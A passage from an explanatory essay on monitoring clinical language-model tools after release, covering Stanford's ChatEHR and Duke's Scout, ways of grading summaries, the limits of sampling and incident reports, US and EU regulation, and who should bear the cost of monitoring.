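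Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, show how this works for ChatEHR, which gives a language model access to a patient's record. Its seven "automations" each repeat one fixed task, such as looking for inpatients who may be suited to hospice care. Clinicians can also type their own questions.

For each new automation, clinicians label a reference set of past cases with the right answers. The team reruns the automation on this set whenever a supplier updates or retires the underlying model. It also periodically retrieves some of the same patients' records again and compares them with the stored copies. If laboratory results present in January are missing in June, the data link is at fault. This check needs no new labels, and missing inputs were the clearest warning sign in Kopanitsa's study.

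Staff also record whether they agree with an automation's output. They agreed with 81% of the hospice suggestions they rated. Clinicians referred about 20% of the confirmed patients to inpatient hospice care, or about 16 patients for every 100 rated suggestions. For an automation that looks for infections after surgery, the target agreement rate is only 10%, because the team designed it to flag many patients so that it misses few infections.

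These percentages cover only flagged patients, so they would not show a rise in missed infections. Rerunning the reference set might show one, but only if the set includes the kinds of infection the screen now misses.

There is little public evidence about what the reviews changed. In an early pilot, nurses could use only one in eight of the shift summaries the model drafted, so the project needed major changes to its prompts and data. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the work by Keyes and colleagues, gives two later examples. A review after launch led Stanford to expand the hospice screen. Another review found that a model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, was not meeting its targets for what happened after it flagged patients. Stanford changed the workflow, and more of these patients then had the recommended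 tests. If the summary is right, checking only the model's accuracy would have missed this problem.

Withdrawals are better documented in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, which describes a large health system whose committees continue to meet after each launch. They have replaced some tools with better versions and removed others from use. The paper presents these changes as proof that the monitoring works. The changes show that the committees act on the faults they find, but not how many they miss.

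### Monitoring free text

No reference set can cover every question a clinician might type into ChatEHR. The team therefore concentrates on summaries, which make up about 30% of queries. A program splits each summary into individual claims and checks each one against the patient's record. Claims the record does not support count as hallucinations, and claims it contradicts count as inaccuracies.

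Suppose ChatEHR summarised Mrs Dunne's stay. If the summary mentioned a CT scan she never had, that would be a hallucination. If it gave her lactate as 1.4 when the laboratory had reported 4.1, that would be an inaccuracy. But if it left out her chills, there would be no claim to check and the summary could still get a perfect score. The method cannot find omissions, which are also hard for clinicians to notice.

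Shah and colleagues applied the method to a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025. The 719 summaries had an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. Half had no more than one error in total, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. The pilot summaries averaged slightly more errors, at 2.49 each. People who reviewed the pilot errors mostly found events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person and mistaken inferences about the purpose of a patient's care. A simple count gives these errors equal weight. Naming the wrong doctor may do no harm, but a summary that wrongly puts a bleed before the start of a blood thinner could lead someone to continue the drug.

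A program does the grading because of the volume of text. ChatEHR produced 23,633 outputs in those three months, an estimated 7,100 of them summaries. If a clinician needed ten minutes to check each summary, checking them all would take almost 1,200 hours, and checking only the sample would take 120.

A sample can also miss rare but dangerous errors. If five of the summaries contained a potentially fatal error, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that a 10% sample would include none of them. User feedback does not make up for this, because only about 5% of ChatEHR's users rate its answers, and a doctor who does not notice a wrong lactate value will not report it.

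### Checking the grader

A grading model makes mistakes too, so clinicians need to check a sample of its decisions. At Stanford, two clinicians reviewed 100 queries that a program had sorted by type. On average, they agreed with its choice of medical task for 73.5% of queries and its choice of language task for 69.5%. These results are a reason for caution about the feedback rates for each task, but they don't measure how well a model finds errors in summaries.

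Overall agreement can also mislead as a measure of a grader, just as accuracy does for a rare finding. The hospital needs to know what share of the wrong claims the grader catches. If five claims in every 100 are wrong, clinicians would have to check about 1,200 randomly chosen claims to test the grader on 60 wrong ones. They would also have to repeat this after any change to the grading model.

*Large language models require a new form of oversight* proposes monitoring the abilities that many tools share, such as summarising, instead of each tool separately. If an update makes a model worse at putting events in order, every tool that uses it for summaries may be affected. The paper would keep human oversight for very high-risk models, but warns that human reviewers also miss errors because they rely too much on AI and lose skill. It suggests that hospitals work with clinicians to find out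 whether models that grade AI output are good enough to take over some of the reviewing. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a non-profit, says good practice for monitoring generated text is still developing.

### Two faults at Duke

Duke University Health System in North Carolina has a similar tool, Scout, which links each claim in an answer to its source in the patient's record. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months and described two faults that the team found before opening Scout to more than 8,000 clinicians in July 2026.

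Clinicians found one of these in April while evaluating a task that drafts discharge summaries. The model sometimes misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. To give an invented example, if a clinician wrote that a patient takes 40 mg of a steroid and will go down to 20 mg after a week, the summary might give the dose as 60 mg. The real errors looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot them. The team told the model to copy medication details word for word and never to calculate a dose, and later added this rule to the instructions behind every Scout task. No affected summary had entered a patient's chart.

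The other fault, which the team found in testing in May, was in the software around the model. Scout checked only once that it had evidence for an answer, so if the part that searches the record failed at the wrong moment, Scout could in principle write an answer without evidence. The check now runs immediately before each answer, and two automatic tests confirm this before every new release.

An earlier review of 187 of Scout's claims had found no fabricated content. That is encouraging, but even if the claims were independent, it would only rule out a fabrication rate above 1.6%. The review also has little bearing on the dose error, in which the model wrongly combined real doses from the notes.

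Duke requires more evidence as a saved prompt spreads to more users. A prompt for up to about five people must succeed on accuracy, completeness and relevance in more than 85% of at least five patient cases. If only five cases are tested, all five must succeed, because four would be only 80%. Five successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. A prompt for up to about 20 people needs at least 30 evaluated runs, and 30 without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 9.5%. These tests can screen out bad prompts, but they are far too small to show how a prompt performs on rare kinds of patient. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

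Only prompts at the highest level need continuous fact-checking by software and audits by a grading model. Two of the 752 saved prompts had been approved at that level by August 2026. Most tasks (81%) did not use a saved prompt, so the main check on those answers was the clinician who asked the question.

### How common monitoring is

Stanford and Duke have their own AI teams, which most hospitals lack. Conteh and colleagues name weak surveillance after release as one of four critical gaps in the regulation of AI in US hospitals. In the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals had tested the accuracy of their predictive models locally, but that figure does not show how many kept checking them.

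Interviews suggest that regular monitoring is uncommon. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, most of the institutions or research groups used ad hoc methods. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody was monitoring anything, so the first step was to check each model at least once a year. A fault that appears just after an annual check can last until the next one. Fang and colleagues write that most AI systems used in radiology lack robust performance monitoring.

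Companies' plans are even harder to assess. Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release. The figure comes from a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, which examined public FDA documents for 692 devices. Some companies may have plans that those documents leave out, and others may not carry out the plans they describe.

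### Why incident reports miss silent failures

Hospitals without regular monitoring depend on staff to report problems. Someone has to notice that an output was wrong, trace the error to the software and take the time to write it up, so staff can report a silent failure only if someone discovers it later. Suppose 100 wrong outputs harm patients. If staff notice 20, trace 10 of those to the software and report one in five of those 10, the hospital receives two reports.

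Probably no one would file a report about the software in Mrs Dunne's case. Her record shows an alert five hours before she collapsed and a doctor who dismissed it. An investigator might blame the doctor and never learn that the score of 22 at 15:00 was calculated without two of its inputs.

In a 2026 survey of 124 respondents by ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, about 31% had seen an AI output that they thought was wrong or misleading, and another 35% were unsure whether they had. The survey is small and does not count outputs, so it cannot give an error rate. Such uncertainty is a basic limit of incident reporting, because people who cannot tell whether they have seen an error are unlikely to report one.

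ECRI now has a reporting channel for AI, and in November 2026 it announced work with the FDA. Collecting reports from many hospitals can reveal a fault that each has seen only once. Such reporting would work best for errors that are visible afterwards, such as a wrong dose in a letter. A fall in reports would be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the software had improved or that staff had stopped checking it.

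### The rules in the United States and Europe

US law exempts some decision-support software from the FDA's rules for medical devices. The software must not analyse images or signals from a medical device, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency applies these conditions. It is more permissive than the 2022 version towards software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

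This guidance still excludes software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, which is sensible because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. For less urgent decisions, the exemption relies on clinicians being able to check the software, but the experiments with deliberately wrong advice suggest that many would miss errors even when they could check.

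Other US rules cover parts of the problem. Conteh and colleagues describe a federal rule requiring transparency about predictive tools in certified record software, and FDA plans in which a company states in advance how it will change a device. They point out that no single body has authority over a system from development to daily use. A hospital could therefore buy a tool that met every rule before release and have no one outside the hospital checking how it performs there.

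Generative devices are harder to fit into this system because they can produce different text from the same input and people can use them for many tasks. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on these devices, which does not bind companies and has drawn competing comments.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties for high-risk systems include monitoring after release, reporting serious incidents and human oversight. But according to a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes the triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The EU's device rules already require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale, but the delay affects the duties written specifically for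 AI, including those that apply to hospitals using it.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring afterwards

Some people want regulators to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, argues that the FDA's traditional review cannot deal with AI devices whose unpredictable outputs appear only in use. It proposes targeted, low-cost surveillance of devices that could seriously harm patients by behaving unpredictably. Companies would periodically retest each device on existing test data, and registries would combine results from many health systems to look for worrying trends.

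There is a good case for this. No test before release can include every combination of illnesses, and some faults, such as the image format problem in Toronto, appear only with live data. Delay can also harm patients if the tool is better than current care. In the first Penda study, clinicians with AI Consult made fewer errors than those without it. A regulator that demanded near-certainty would have kept the tool from their patients for years.

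The case against relying on monitoring is that it may never happen, or may miss the failures that matter. Retesting a device on the old data would show whether it had changed, but would not reveal weaknesses the data never covered. If nearly all the patients with pneumothorax in a test set had chest drains, repeating the test every month would still be a poor measure of how the device performs on patients without one. Registries need labels, which arrive late and often leave out missed cases. Meanwhile, the first patients carry a risk they may not know about.

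The strength of each side's case depends on how quickly the disease progresses. Suppose a tool misses the disease in 20 of the 4,000 patients it assesses each month, and monitoring takes three months to find the fault. By then the tool has missed 60 patients. If it screens for diabetic eye disease, the clinic can call all 60 back for another photograph and most will have lost little, but if it screens for sepsis, nobody can undo the delay. Releasing a tool despite more uncertainty is therefore easier to justify for slow diseases than for emergencies.

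A staged release avoids some of this conflict. Duke ran a randomised trial and gave several hundred people access to Scout before the wider launch, and the team found both faults during this period. The tool was already in use, but fewer patients were at risk and the users had agreed to take part in research. Even so, several hundred users may never meet the rare patient for whom the tool fails.

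### Who should pay

Shah and colleagues report that ChatEHR's interactive tool costs about $1,500 a month in model fees, or $0.16 per query. Grading a tenth of its answers with a similarly priced model would add about $150 a month. The staff who build reference sets, check the grader and follow up problems cost more. Keyes and colleagues name effort and cost as obstacles for health systems with limited resources. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it improved care but raised its cost by 20%.

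The argument for making developers pay for monitoring is that they profit from each sale, know how the model works and can correct a fault for every customer at once. A developer can also run a test once that hundreds of hospitals would otherwise each have to run. If hospitals had to pay instead, poorer ones, which are less likely to test their models, would have to choose between unmonitored tools and none.

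But developers have a commercial reason to find few faults, and they often cannot see patients' outcomes. They may also pass the cost of monitoring on to hospitals through higher prices, and a fixed cost would be hardest on small companies. Hospitals have the outcome data, and only they can find out why a blood pressure reading stayed on a slip of paper or why staff ignored an alert. If the developer paid for all monitoring, a hospital would also have less reason to fix problems it caused.

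It would make sense to divide the cost according to who can find and fix each fault. Developers could pay to retest a model after every update and to investigate faults that appear at several sites. Hospitals could pay to check their own data links and how staff respond, with public support for those that cannot afford it. The cost of labels is harder to assign, because the hospital holds the records but the developer and its other customers also benefit from the results. The developer could pay hospitals for labelled samples, and an independent registry could choose the patients and calculate the results so that the developer could not pick the easy cases.
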